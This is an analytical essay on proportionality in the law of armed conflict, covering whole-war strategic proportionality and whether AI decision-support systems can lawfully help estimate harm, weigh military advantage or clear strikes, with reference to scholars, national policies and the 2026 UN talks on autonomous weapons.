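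Roscini argues the opposite, that necessity and proportionality apply until the defence ends. A response that was proportionate at first can become disproportionate as the threat shrinks. The ICJ's judgments fit this view better. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the court objected that American operations had continued long after the period in which an armed attack by Nicaragua could reasonably be presumed. In a 2005 judgment, it held that Uganda's seizure of airports and towns in Congo, hundreds of kilometres from the border, was excessive. In *Oil Platforms*, it considered the scale of the whole American operation instead of assessing the strikes in isolation. The court could hardly have made these findings if the two requirements applied only to the first day of fighting.

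Lubell and Cohen, however, aren't sure that states accept continuous application, or that its supporters have explained what it would require of a government during a war.

### A principle for the whole war

Some wars would remain outside the self-defence test even if everyone accepted Roscini's view. A government that fights rebels on its own territory doesn't normally have to justify itself under the Charter, and the rebels have no right of self-defence for the test to limit. Lubell and Cohen point out that most conflicts of the past half-century have been within states. Other conflicts stop and restart for decades, until it is hard to tell which side is defending itself.

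Lubell and Cohen use Israel's operations in Gaza before 2020 as their main example. Israel held that if it could justify the civilian deaths in each operation, the law of armed conflict did not require it to assess the total. They accept that this could be a correct reading of the proportionality test for attacks, but find it morally dubious that the total should be legally irrelevant.

The proposed principle of strategic proportionality requires that the overall harm a party expects from the war not outweigh the legitimate strategic aims it expects to achieve. It would bind every party to every armed conflict, including rebels, from beginning to end.

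The government and the high command would apply proportionality at the strategic level, rather than soldiers and field commanders, who lack the necessary information and have no say in the war's direction. Soldiers and field commanders must still refuse manifestly unlawful orders. Bohrer and Osiel also treat the strategic level separately, but under jus ad bellum proportionality.

Leaders would make the assessment before the war starts, and again when they authorise a weapon that greatly changes the likely harm or approve a new targeting policy or bank of targets. In between, they would have to keep it under review. Lubell and Cohen set no timetable, because cabinets and general staffs already meet regularly to discuss a war's toll. As an example, the two cite NATO's debates in 1999 about whether to intensify the bombing of Yugoslavia when that was likely to kill more civilians.

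Harm would include effects that no single strike causes, such as the mental effects of living under bombardment for months, a wrecked economy, or disease, as in Yemen's cholera outbreak. It would also include harm to neighbouring states, for example when large numbers of refugees threaten their stability. The total matters for cluster munitions, for example, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. A state that has not joined the treaty banning them might justify each use separately while the long-term danger to civilians keeps growing. Its leaders would have to weigh that accumulated danger before releasing the weapon to their forces.

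Leaders could also count broader aims, such as the safety of their troops, control of a particular area, the defence of natural resources and the morale of their own population. A commander may not count some of these as military advantage when judging a single attack.

Lubell and Cohen apply the principle regardless of who started the war, but they don't explain which of an invader's aims would count as "legitimate". If conquest doesn't count, an invader has nothing to weigh against the harm, and the principle adds little to the ban on invading. If conquest does count, what the invader hopes to gain by breaking the law weighs in its favor. They also leave for later study how to treat harm to enemy soldiers, and they are unsure whether a court could apply the principle.

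### Existing law or a proposal

Lubell and Cohen describe the principle as "at least" *lex ferenda*, meaning law as it should become. They deny inventing a rule, because they believe its foundations already exist. They cite Francisco Suárez, a Spanish theologian of the early seventeenth century, who wrote that a war must keep due proportion at its beginning, while it is being fought and after victory. They add that courts in many countries already weigh the harm of a government's action against its benefit.

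They also appeal to what states do. The United States left Vietnam in 1973 after heavy American and Vietnamese casualties, and Israel withdrew from Lebanon in 2000 without achieving most of its declared goals. Governments often stop short of victory, which suggests that they recognise some limit on the harm a war may cause.

But a practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. A government that leaves a war because its soldiers are dying and its voters are angry hasn't shown that it holds this belief. Lubell and Cohen admit that proving the belief is the harder part of their argument. They answer that governments and international bodies often call a use of force "disproportionate" when neither body of law, as lawyers usually read it, explains the complaint. The European Union said this of Israel's use of force in Lebanon in July 2006. But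 Lubell and Cohen also warn that states' declarations about the use of force usually serve political ends and are poor statements of law, which weakens the evidence they most need.

Schmitt objects more bluntly in the Lieber Institute essay that current law provides no basis for adding up civilian harm across several attacks or a campaign and comparing it with the overall strategic advantage. Lubell and Cohen can reply that he is describing the test for attacks, which they would leave unchanged. They can also point out that necessity and proportionality in self-defence have no treaty text either, and that courts and states developed both over time. The second reply is a fair account of how strategic proportionality could become law, but does not show that it has already done so.

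The principle is best read as a proposal, and some parts of it are newer than others. If O'Meara is right about total harm, a state acting in self-defence already has to do much of what Lubell and Cohen ask. The duty the principle would place on governments in civil wars and on armed groups is new.

### Why lawyers keep the two bodies of law apart

A more serious worry is that a principle designed to protect civilians could end up excusing their deaths. The law of armed conflict binds the aggressor and the victim equally, as the preamble of *Additional Protocol I* confirms. According to van den Boogaard (2019) in *Proportionality in international humanitarian law*, this is because armed forces would otherwise use the enemy's guilt as an excuse for breaking the rules.

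Judges have sometimes been tempted to favor the side with the more just cause. A trial chamber of the Special Court for Sierra Leone reduced the sentences of Fofana and Kondewa because their side had fought to restore the legitimate government. The appeals chamber reversed this and called the equal treatment of the parties a bedrock of the law.

By contrast, the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that a level of civilian harm that was morally permissible in fighting Nazi Germany could not have been permissible in the Falklands or Kosovo, because less was at stake. This would be a dangerous rule for commanders, because a general who weighs one apartment building against the survival of the nation will always bomb the building. As Sloane explains in *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, if military advantage meant victory in the war, almost any attack would arguably be proportionate,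 however many civilians it killed.

The ICJ considered a closely related problem in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It found that their use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but said it could not decide whether their use would be lawful for a state defending its very survival. Marco Sassòli, a Swiss scholar, warned that if survival could loosen the rules on how to fight, humanitarian law "as we know it" would end. Christopher Greenwood, a British lawyer who later joined the court, read the opinion more generously, as requiring a state that uses such a weapon to satisfy the law of self-defence as well as the law of armed conflict. Self-defence then adds a restriction without removing any. Van den Boogaard likewise concludes that the opinion's vague wording is no reason to abandon the principle that the same rules bind all parties to a conflict.

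Lubell and Cohen answer the warning as Greenwood does. A war's aims might justify extending the fighting to a new region, but every attack there would still have to pass the ordinary proportionality test, which uses a narrower idea of military advantage. Their logic is sound, because a strategic test would be a second prohibition and could not make lawful an attack that the ordinary test forbids.

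In practice, people may treat a limit as an allowance. If a cabinet decides that the province justifies 1,200 civilian deaths and the army has caused 700 so far, staff officers may feel that they have 500 left. A strike that would kill forty people for very little gain would then seem acceptable. Lubell and Cohen's principle doesn't permit that reasoning, but any official figure for the whole war would encourage it.

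### What help AI could give

Roscini asks whether AI could help a state judge whether its self-defence is necessary and proportionate. He sees a fairly large supporting role for it. Software could search diplomatic messages, military movements and past conflicts for signs that a crisis is about to turn violent, or that an attacker will strike again. It could run war games to look for peaceful alternatives. Once fighting has begun, it could forecast blast damage, map where civilians are likely to gather and estimate environmental harm from satellite images. It could also work quickly, which matters in a cyber attack that may leave very little time to react.

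A state must assess necessity and proportionality using the information reasonably available to it. Roscini suggests that AI could raise the level of diligence required by making more information available. For example, a government that had a good model of civilian movements but never consulted it would have a weaker excuse for misjudging the harm to civilians.

Roscini's main doubt is whether proportionality in self-defence can be encoded. It depends on ideas such as reasonableness and excessiveness, which vary with context and, unlike a speed limit, have no fixed threshold. A program would have to compare the need to repel an attack with the damage done in repelling it. Roscini notes that encoding would be less of a problem if the response were compared with the attack suffered, since those are more alike, but he and most scholars think that standard is wrong.

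Relying on a 2019 ICRC report, he also argues that AI systems can recognise objects but can't understand concepts or reason abstractly. This describes the image-recognition software of that time better than current language models, which can discuss reasonableness at length. A learned system needs examples with correct answers attached, rather than a programmer's definition of "excessive". There is no agreed set of wars that experts have marked as proportionate or disproportionate, and more capable software would not remove that difficulty.

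Roscini also worries about mistakes, including those a person might have avoided. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American depth charges exploded near a Soviet submarine whose commander wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Another officer was not convinced that war had begun and refused to authorise the launch. Roscini wonders whether a machine would have recommended against it too.

Forecasting could also tempt states to strike earlier. Some commentators argue that if AI predicts attacks better than people can, the law should let states act on threats that are further off. For example, a system might predict from a foreign leader's history and behaviour that he will eventually invade his neighbour. Roscini objects that attacking on the basis of such a forecast treats a probability as a certainty. Even if the forecast were right, a long warning would leave more time for diplomacy,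 so an early attack would be harder to justify as necessary.

He therefore wants people to keep responsibility for such decisions. If a system is ever allowed to start a defensive action itself, a person must be able to stop it when an error appears, a peaceful option opens up or the UN Security Council takes effective measures. He would also accept AI that only supports decisions, but with training, safety protocols and limits on speed, because hurried officials can end up approving its output without scrutiny. A system that reports a 90 per cent chance of attack should at least show the basis for that figure. The ICJ has said that the necessity of a measure taken in self-defence is a "strict and objective" requirement, and a government can't show that it met this requirement by citing a number it doesn't understand.

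### Few wars, hidden intentions and changing aims

Roscini compares forecasting another attack with the software that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The military problem is much harder, because courts handle huge numbers of broadly similar defendants and can check within a few years who was arrested again. Relatively few armed attacks between states have occurred since 1945, and they differ so much that one may be of little use in predicting another. Simulated crises, including those in which language models play the leaders, can add only invented cases.

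Systems that predict rare events also raise many false alarms. Suppose four of 200 tense confrontations lead to an armed attack. A system that predicts all four, and wrongly predicts an attack in 5 per cent of the other 196, will give about fourteen warnings, ten of them false. A government that struck first after every warning would usually be attacking a state that was not going to attack, and it might never find out, because nobody could observe what the other state would have done otherwise.

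The adversary's intentions are harder to learn than its troop numbers. A leader may hide them, or may not have decided yet. An enemy who suspects software is monitoring its railways can also send empty trains to the border. Roscini mentions deepfakes and forged network addresses as ways to make a system falsely detect an attack or attribute one to the wrong state. Data from past crises may not help against an opponent who has studied the same crises.

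Political aims are a different kind of input, because leaders choose them and can change them. Lubell and Cohen note that President George H. W. Bush and Saddam Hussein both shifted their objectives during the 1991 Gulf War. A system trained on a government's earlier speeches and orders might infer that the government wants the whole province back when the cabinet has just decided to settle for the river line. The system would then weigh the 1,200 expected deaths against a gain that the government no longer seeks. If the cabinet has never stated its aim clearly, the system has to assume one before it can assess whether the harm is excessive.

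## Legal arguments and official positions on delegating the judgement

Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I* places the proportionality test on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When the Protocol was adopted in 1977, that meant people, but the article doesn't specify how they must reach their conclusion. Commanders have long relied on an engineer's estimate of blast effects or an intelligence officer's guess about the enemy's plans, and the Protocol doesn't forbid them from using software for either. Lawyers disagree about how much of the assessment software can supply before the commander is no longer making the decision.

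Eric Jensen, an American scholar of the law of war, finds no consensus among states that the law requires a human decision in selecting and engaging targets. Other scholars think the law does require one, because its rules are addressed to people and require qualitative judgements. Most of this debate concerns autonomous weapons, so some of the arguments need adapting before they apply to software that only advises.

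### The harm estimate

Delegation is easiest to defend for the harm estimate. Zając (2023), a philosopher writing about the ethics of autonomous weapons, argues that different people can perform the three parts of the proportionality test. In his view, whether a 2,000-pound bomb dropped on a bridge will also bring down the inhabited building beside it is a question of physics, not ethics. Armed forces already use software to make such predictions, and he notes that even sceptics of autonomous weapons accept that machines can do the basic calculation.

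He also argues for treating the harm estimate as a separate task from judging whether the harm is excessive. Few of the lawyers and philosophers who debate proportionality could calculate the effects of a blast themselves. If a valid judgement of excessiveness required that skill, almost none of them could judge any case, real or hypothetical.

But physics covers only part of the estimate. Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar whose work Human Rights Watch cites, considers a program that reports how many civilians are in an area. The program also has to identify people who are not civilians and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, because the harm estimate excludes both groups. If its training data treated armed men of a certain age as fighters, it would omit an armed farmer guarding his animals from the estimate. The commander would see a lower number, presented as a measurement, without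 knowing that it depended on a disputed legal classification.

Indirect harm raises a similar problem. In another of Zając's examples, a strike on a bridge also damages a power plant, and people die of treatable illnesses because they can't charge their phones to call an ambulance. He would count those deaths, although he expects some lawyers to disagree. He thinks staff could give the machine a database of power plants, hospitals and waterworks, since these rarely move. That seems right for waterworks, but the number of people in a school can change in an afternoon if displaced families take shelter there. The software's developers also have to decide whether to count indirect deaths at all, and their choice settles a legal question for every commander who later uses it.

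The reasonable commander standard probably permits a commander to rely on such an estimate if doing so is reasonable. Woodcock would require at least a basic understanding of how the system works, an explanation of why it produced this output, and a justification of how the commander used it. Many learned systems can't provide that explanation. One could reply that a pilot can have good reason to trust a weather forecast without being able to explain it, as long as someone has measured how often such forecasts are wrong. Human Rights Watch doubts that tests of military AI can give that assurance, because simulations and trials show only part of how a system behaves and data from one war may be a poor guide to another. The law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate for such estimates.

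Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a faster method of attack can't use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. This is persuasive when the attacker sets the pace, as with a list of fixed targets, but less so when the enemy creates the urgency, as when a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town.

### The advantage estimate

Software can often quantify the expected harm, but Zając thinks it can almost never do so for the expected military advantage. Commanders rarely know how many lives an attack will save, and they have no other simple unit for measuring its military advantage.

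He also thinks people estimate advantage differently at different levels of command. A soldier may destroy a tank because it is about to kill him, or because his side will eventually win if it keeps destroying more tanks than it loses. A general may want the same tank destroyed because it blocks the road chosen for next week's offensive. Lower ranks either trust the general's assessment or make a much simpler one from what they can see.

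Yoram Dinstein goes further and treats the military advantage as depending on the attacking commander's state of mind. A tank would matter less, for example, if the commander had chosen another road. Software can't discover the commander's plan by observing the tank, however good its sensors are, so somebody has to enter it. Zając adds that a commander who overvalues a useless hill has made a bad estimate, and that the commander's attachment to the hill does not excuse the civilian deaths. If he is right, software that faithfully reproduces a commander's priorities may also reproduce an unreasonable estimate.

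William Boothby, a British expert on targeting law, has suggested that staff may be able to partly avoid this problem by setting a generic value in advance for a type of object, such as a tank. Zając adopts the idea for weapons that seek out military vehicles, since losing a tank weakens the enemy in almost any circumstances. The weapon would ignore any extra value the tank has in the particular situation, so it would tend to underestimate the military advantage and attack less often than a person would.

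Marcus Wagner, another legal scholar, objects that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar at a particular moment will be worth. Zając replies that this must be possible a few hours ahead, since otherwise no one could lawfully fire a torpedo, which also takes time to arrive. That answers Wagner for short periods, but the generic value is not always a safe minimum. If a fifth of the tanks in a sector are abandoned wrecks that the system can't recognise, one strike in five gains almost nothing, and may even destroy a tank that the attacker's own side could have captured. Zając accepts that such mistakes are likely and expects the commander to allow for them.

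The generic value is also much less useful higher up the chain of command. Van den Boogaard would not let autonomous weapons decide at the operational or strategic level without a commander's input, because political factors affect the military advantage there.

### Clearing every action in advance

Crootof, Arendt and Zając all argue that autonomous weapons can comply with proportionality, but they accept that the machines they consider can't judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. Crootof and Zając try to show that a person can make that judgement before the machine acts.

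In *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015), Rebecca Crootof responded to Sebastian Wuschka's argument that autonomous weapons necessarily violate the proportionality rule because they can't be trusted to apply it. She replied that an autonomous weapon is a weapon, not a commander, and that the law requires a human commander to use it lawfully, given what is known at the time of deployment. In her view, the law does not require the weapon's makers to program a response to every possible situation in war.

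Crootof argues that a commander may authorise an autonomous weapon after determining that any action it could take within a defined area and a limited time would be proportionate. Her example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for enemy radars and destroys them. The person who launches it doesn't know which radar it will hit, but knows what kind of target it attacks, where it will search and for how long. Crootof would generally rule out long unsupervised missions and missions in unknown territory.

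The word "any" means that a strike on each possible target must be proportionate, so the commander can't average across them. Suppose the search area contains six radars, five on bare hills and one on the roof of a clinic. Unless a strike on the clinic roof would be proportionate, the area must exclude the clinic. If the enemy can move a radar onto the roof in twenty minutes, a clearance that was sound at launch may be out of date when the weapon arrives.

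Rieke Arendt replied on Völkerrechtsblog six weeks later that Crootof's examples were not autonomous. She defined an automated weapon as one that gives a fixed response to a given input, as the Harpy does when it detects a radar, and an autonomous weapon as one that has some discretion over its response. A weapon with that discretion takes part in deciding on the attack, so the final proportionality assessment falls to the weapon. Arendt saw no problem with giving such a weapon a program to simulate harm, and thought staff could assign values to expected targets. But nobody had found a way to quantify the weighing of harm against those values. She concluded that such a weapon may lawfully carry out only attacks that are unlikely to cause any civilian harm.

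Her definition doesn't fit learned systems well. A learned system can give the same response to the same image every time and still surprise its users when given an image unlike those in its training data. Advance clearance depends on whether the commander can foresee the response, and a system without any discretion may fail that test. It is also hard to see how a legal duty can fall on a machine that no court can try. Arendt's practical restriction is still useful, because an attack with no expected civilian harm needs no excessiveness judgement, but it relies entirely on the machine's forecast that nobody will be hurt.

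In 2023, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed an approach close to Crootof's in draft articles on autonomous weapons submitted to the UN talks. Under the articles, to implement proportionality, a state would have to consider which civilians are likely to be present in the area and period of operation, and how well the weapon performs. The articles were a proposal and were not binding.

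Decision support may need advance clearance even when a person approves each strike. For example, an operational commander might order the staff to approve every target that the system ranks in its top fifty, provided the harm estimate is below four deaths. The order then decides most cases, and the officer who signs each approval exercises little judgement. By Crootof's reasoning, the order is lawful only if the commander could judge beforehand that every strike meeting those two conditions would be proportionate. This would be difficult to show, because a rank on a list gives the commander far less information about a target than a description such as "enemy radar" does.

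### A price for each kind of target

Zając builds on the same idea. A commander decides how much civilian harm would be excessive for a strike on a specific target, and the machine attacks only if its own estimate of the harm stays within that limit. Generals would set the limit for the most important targets, and colonels or majors for lesser ones. Each limit would also expire, because a target's military value can change. A railway line that supplies the enemy will probably matter as much tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may have no military value within an hour.

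He then extends the method to whole classes of target. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths would be too many for destroying one tank in a particular sector, a figure Zając calls a "price tag". At present, a pilot who wants a strike to go ahead may consciously or unconsciously lower the harm estimate until it fits the limit. Zając sees an advantage in software because it lacks this motive, though he doesn't claim that it is free of bias in general.

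Daniele Amoroso, an Italian lawyer, rejects assigning each target a number of acceptable civilian deaths because doing so turns proportionality into a merely quantitative exercise. He quotes Louise Doswald-Beck, who wrote that nobody can say "a factory is worth x civilians". Zając agrees that no exact figure is correct, but thinks reasonable people can agree on the extremes. For example, he holds that in most circumstances one civilian death is not excessive for destroying a tank, but a hundred are. He argues that without such agreement, commanders and courts would have no way to apply the proportionality rule.

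This defends the extremes, but a price tag has to be one number, and most possible numbers lie between the extremes. Zając himself says that plausible answers to such questions can differ by a factor of ten or more. Sorting harm and advantage into categories doesn't help much. J. D. Wright proposed rating each as marginal, moderate or substantial, which gives nine combinations, but Zając points out that people would then disagree about what counts as "moderate".

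A stricter rule would make the number easier to choose. The philosopher and lawyer Adil Haque argues that soldiers should hold back unless an attack is clearly proportionate, whereas the law as usually read also permits doubtful cases. Under Haque's rule, the number would be near the bottom of the range, where few people would call the harm excessive. Zając believes his scheme can meet that standard, though it would mean forgoing some attacks that a human commander could lawfully order, and he welcomes the added caution.

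He also compares price tags with the formulas that health authorities used to distribute COVID vaccines, which were fairer than leaving the choice to each local doctor's intuition. The comparison holds for consistency but for little else, because a vaccine formula distributes a benefit among people the authority answers to, while a price tag sets how many people an army may kill, and those people usually have no say in it.

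Zając limits price tags to tactical decisions in wars of attrition, where commanders face much the same choice thousands of times. He grants that a formula would be too crude for operational and strategic decisions, and he wants people to assess each of those targets individually. He also doubts that lawyers and ethicists could supply enough correctly solved cases to train a machine to judge excessiveness, and prefers to give it direct instructions. His argument therefore supports letting a machine apply a limit that people have set, but not letting a learned system choose the limit itself.

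To support his argument, he relies on the scholar Maziar Homayounnejad's view that small-unit commanders should not halt an attack on their own initiative unless the civilian harm is extreme, because they don't know the target's military value. This conflicts with Article 57 of the treaty, which has no such exception to the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. A junior officer's ignorance of the target's value can affect what is apparent to that officer, but it doesn't raise the amount of harm the rule allows.

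### A judgement owed by a person

The ICRC has long held that the law of armed conflict binds people, who must make the judgements it requires in each context and can't transfer them to a machine. It does not object to all decision support. A report the ICRC published on these systems includes the argument that faster and broader analysis could help commanders comply with the law and reduce the danger to civilians. Human Rights Watch says the law presupposes that decision-makers have the training, information and time to exercise judgement.

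The ICRC argues from the fact that the law holds a person responsible, but that fact alone doesn't show how the person must reach the judgement. A commander who approves a strike after a legal adviser says it is proportionate remains responsible, and few lawyers would call this procedure unlawful. A defender of delegation can ask why it should be different when a machine gives the advice.

The best answer is that a commander can question a human adviser, who can explain which facts mattered, admit that the estimate of the number of residents is a week old, and change the advice. If a system gives only a verdict, the commander can examine nothing but its past record, and nobody can compile a record of correct judgements about excessiveness without first agreeing on which judgements are correct. This argument is stronger than the bare claim that the duty belongs to a person, but its conclusion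 is weaker because it would allow a system that gave reasons a commander could check.

Woodcock distinguishes systems that supply information from systems that recommend whether an attack is proportionate. She considers the second kind unfit for purpose, for three reasons.

- Commanders must judge each attack in its own circumstances. A learned system judges it by how well it matches patterns in the training data, and may rely on a feature that is statistically useful but legally irrelevant.
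- The reasonable commander standard is qualitative. Its meaning comes from shared military training and experience, and commanders develop it by continuing to make these decisions.
- Excessiveness involves valuing human life, which people can do because they are themselves sentient and mortal. A machine is neither.

The objection that these systems reason from patterns in past examples is convincing for a program that returns "87 per cent likely to be proportionate". It is less convincing for current language models, which can discuss the particular facts of a case and give reasons, although a commander still couldn't assume that those reasons produced the answer. Lawyers also compare new cases with old ones, so reasoning from past examples can't be the whole objection. The difference is that a good lawyer can explain why an old case is a poor guide to the new one.

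The argument from mortality is the hardest to turn into law. Woodcock accepts that the proportionality test doesn't commit commanders to any ethical theory. A callous commander can still comply by ordering only strikes that a reasonable commander would order. If the law doesn't require compassion from commanders, it is hard to see why a lack of compassion alone should disqualify a machine's advice.

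Woodcock's most important claim survives these objections because it concerns how advice affects the commander's reasoning. Without a recommendation, a commander has to weigh eleven deaths against a river crossing. If the screen already shows "proportionate", the task becomes deciding whether there is a reason to disagree, perhaps while a busy staff waits. A recommendation can change the reasoning in this way even when it is right. Woodcock extends the worry to systems that only supply information, since a program that selects what a commander sees also affects what the commander considers relevant. Her legal argument can't establish how often this happens or how much it matters, because those are empirical questions.

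### A rule that adapts too easily

Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, doubt that proportionality can do much to restrain decision-support technology. They argue that proportionality began as limited discretion within a particular rule and grew into a general way of seeking compromise. In their view, it has become a "master norm" that changes other rules by stealth and lets new technologies pass as lawful. They argue that AI suits it especially well because both rely on cost-benefit analysis and encourage people to represent the world as data.

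Unlike the ICRC's argument, theirs implies that a force could adopt decision support, keep a commander's signature on every strike and call the whole process proportionate, and that little in the law would prevent this. They treat legal commentaries as an older form of decision support, since officers consult those too. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* similarly argues that AI makes targeting law more mechanical and objective, and *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* traces the habit of quantifying such decisions to the Vietnam War.

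Gunneflo and Noll's concern is serious when it comes to judging excessiveness, because a numerical output can make an unresolved moral disagreement look like a completed calculation. One can reply that the proportionality rule was vague long before anyone used AI, and that its vagueness has always favoured attackers. Other rules, such as the ban on attacking civilians and the duty to take precautions, are also less flexible. But these replies don't address the excessiveness judgement itself.

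### What governments have adopted

The Protocol and customary law, where they apply, bind a force whatever tools it uses. If software leads a commander to order a disproportionate strike, the strike is unlawful even though no treaty mentions the software. Nearly everything governments have written specifically about human judgement and AI is policy, which they can change without another state's consent.

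The main American document is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Levels" here means degrees of judgement, not levels of command. The directive covers software that finds or prioritises targets as part of a weapon system, but it doesn't clearly cover a separate program that ranks buildings for a planning staff. The department's 2020 ethical principles applied to all its AI. They called for personnel to use appropriate judgement and care, but didn't specify what that meant for proportionality.

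The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, concluded in 2021 that the moral reasoning in proportionality decisions remains a human commander's responsibility. The Pentagon's public position on its use of AI in targeting is that people make the final decisions. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States has also described using AI in its operations against Iran to identify potential targets and speed up decisions. These statements can both be true, because the Pentagon's assurance covers only who approves a strike, not whether that person had time to examine the harm estimate or knew what military advantage the system had assumed.

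Congress has been most specific about nuclear weapons. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill introduced in 2023, would bar federal money for a system that launches a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The defence authorisation act for 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Neither text addresses who must make the proportionality judgement in a conventional air strike.

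British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or setting the weapon's limits beforehand, so the policy leaves room for Crootof's kind of advance clearance. Britain has also told the UN talks that states need to clarify how different degrees of autonomy affect the proportionality assessment.

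British forces are trying to make targeting much faster. Human Rights Watch describes Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system that British troops tested in Estonia in 2025. The army presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and help double the army's lethality. Reports indicate that a person remains involved in the system's decisions, but that officials have not ruled out more autonomy later.

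The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. According to the State Department, it covers decision-support systems that help defence leaders "at all levels". States that endorse it agree to train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias. However, the declaration is not legally binding, and it doesn't give a minister, an operational commander and a pilot different duties when they use a system's output.

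### The UN talks

Two UN processes dealt with these questions in 2026. In one, General Assembly resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June on military AI, including decision support. These meetings were not treaty negotiations. In its briefing for them, Human Rights Watch asked for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have adopted safeguards, including a requirement that systems work at a speed and scale their users can mentally follow.

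The older and more advanced process covers only lethal autonomous weapons. It takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the treaty's group of governmental experts, allowed the use of these weapons only in accordance with the law of armed conflict, including proportionality. It also contained a provision on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

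Where that phrase appears in the text matters for decision support. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair moved it from the part about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. If existing law already requires human judgement, the requirement should also apply when a commander uses advisory software, but if the requirement is specific to autonomous weapons, the commander can argue that it doesn't apply.

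The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told a later meeting (United Nations, 2026). According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report includes the principle that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but the group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability under pressure from states including Russia and the United States. Woodcock thinks a system needs similar properties before a commander can rely on it at all.

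Consensus on the wording also hid disagreement about its effect. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to human judgement and control create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

In a paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) proposed much firmer rules, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to objects that are military objectives by nature. A tank would qualify, but the warehouse with the command post would not, because it is a military objective only through its use. Under these rules, a decision-support system could still recommend bombing the warehouse.

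In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend its legal form, so a binding protocol remains possible. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a completed treaty by the end of the year. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

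Even a strong treaty from this process might not cover decision-support systems. Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons. A treaty that did cover decision support would also have to specify whose judgement it protects. "Context-appropriate" control could mean one thing for a pilot with seconds to act and another for a general staff with a week, but the phrase does not specify which judgements either must make.

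## Using an assessment made at one level to decide at another

Armed forces pass assessments up and down the chain of command. A planning cell's forecast for one strike goes into a general's briefing, and the general's priorities reach a pilot as orders. A figure that was sound for its original purpose can mislead someone who receives it at another level.

Van den Boogaard's *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes how machines might exchange assessments between levels. He wants harm and advantage estimated at every level, so an autonomous weapon would belong to a network in which headquarters constantly sends it data about the wider operation and the weapon reports back what it observes. If one attack achieves what the commander wanted from the whole operation, the remaining attacks offer less military advantage, and headquarters can change the plan. Van den Boogaard thinks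 this could reduce civilian harm.

The exchange depends on a link that the enemy may jam or hack. He points out that worries about such interference are one reason for developing autonomous weapons. A weapon that keeps working after it loses contact is most useful when the link is down, but nobody can then update it if its target no longer matters.

He then imagines a swarm of armed drones attacking moving military targets in a city. Each attack is proportionate alone, but together they start fires and cut off every escape route, so the total harm may be excessive. Suppose a district has four roads out, and each of four strikes would block one road and kill two people. Each forecast assumes that residents can leave by the other three roads. Adding the forecasts gives eight deaths, but hundreds of people could die if all four roads are blocked and the fires spread. The staff have to run the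 forecast again for the four strikes together to estimate this harm.

Van den Boogaard concludes that harm must be calculated for the swarm as a whole, at the operational level. He insists on a human commander's input at both the operational and strategic levels, because of the political factors involved.

### The level or the kind of input

He ties the need for a commander to the level of command, but his reason concerns the information that commanders use at that level. Much operational work involves no political judgement. For example, whether four fires will close four roads depends on streets, buildings and wind. In his 2019 thesis, van den Boogaard gives another example: planners can normally ignore the failure rate of weapons in a single attack, but not in a large operation. If one bomb in twenty goes astray, a single bomb will usually hit its target. In an operation with 40 bombs,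 the chance that at least one goes astray is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent, which software is well suited to calculate.

The assessment of a single strike, however, can depend on the plan for a whole campaign. Van den Boogaard compares an air strike on a tank, in a village that nobody yet plans to capture, with a strike on an anti-aircraft system. The tank matters because it threatens nearby troops. The anti-aircraft system may be just as small a target, but destroying it can open the way for every later operation, so assessing that strike, unlike the strike on the tank, requires knowing the campaign plan. He argues that a commander who counts this wider advantage must also take a wider view of the harm.

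The kind of input therefore explains his conclusion better than the level does. Some inputs are facts that a system could receive or learn, such as the number of trucks at a depot, while others are political choices. A system might correctly predict what ministers will choose, but that would not give it the authority to choose for them. Political choices are more common at the higher levels, so a rule based on levels would work fairly well. It would fail for a pilot whose target loses its value if ministers agree to a truce that night.

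This version of the argument also depends less on the state of technology. Van den Boogaard doubted that machines could take in the full context of an attack as a person does, but he limited that doubt to the present. Newer software may handle more context than he expected, but that would not give it the authority to set a government's aims.

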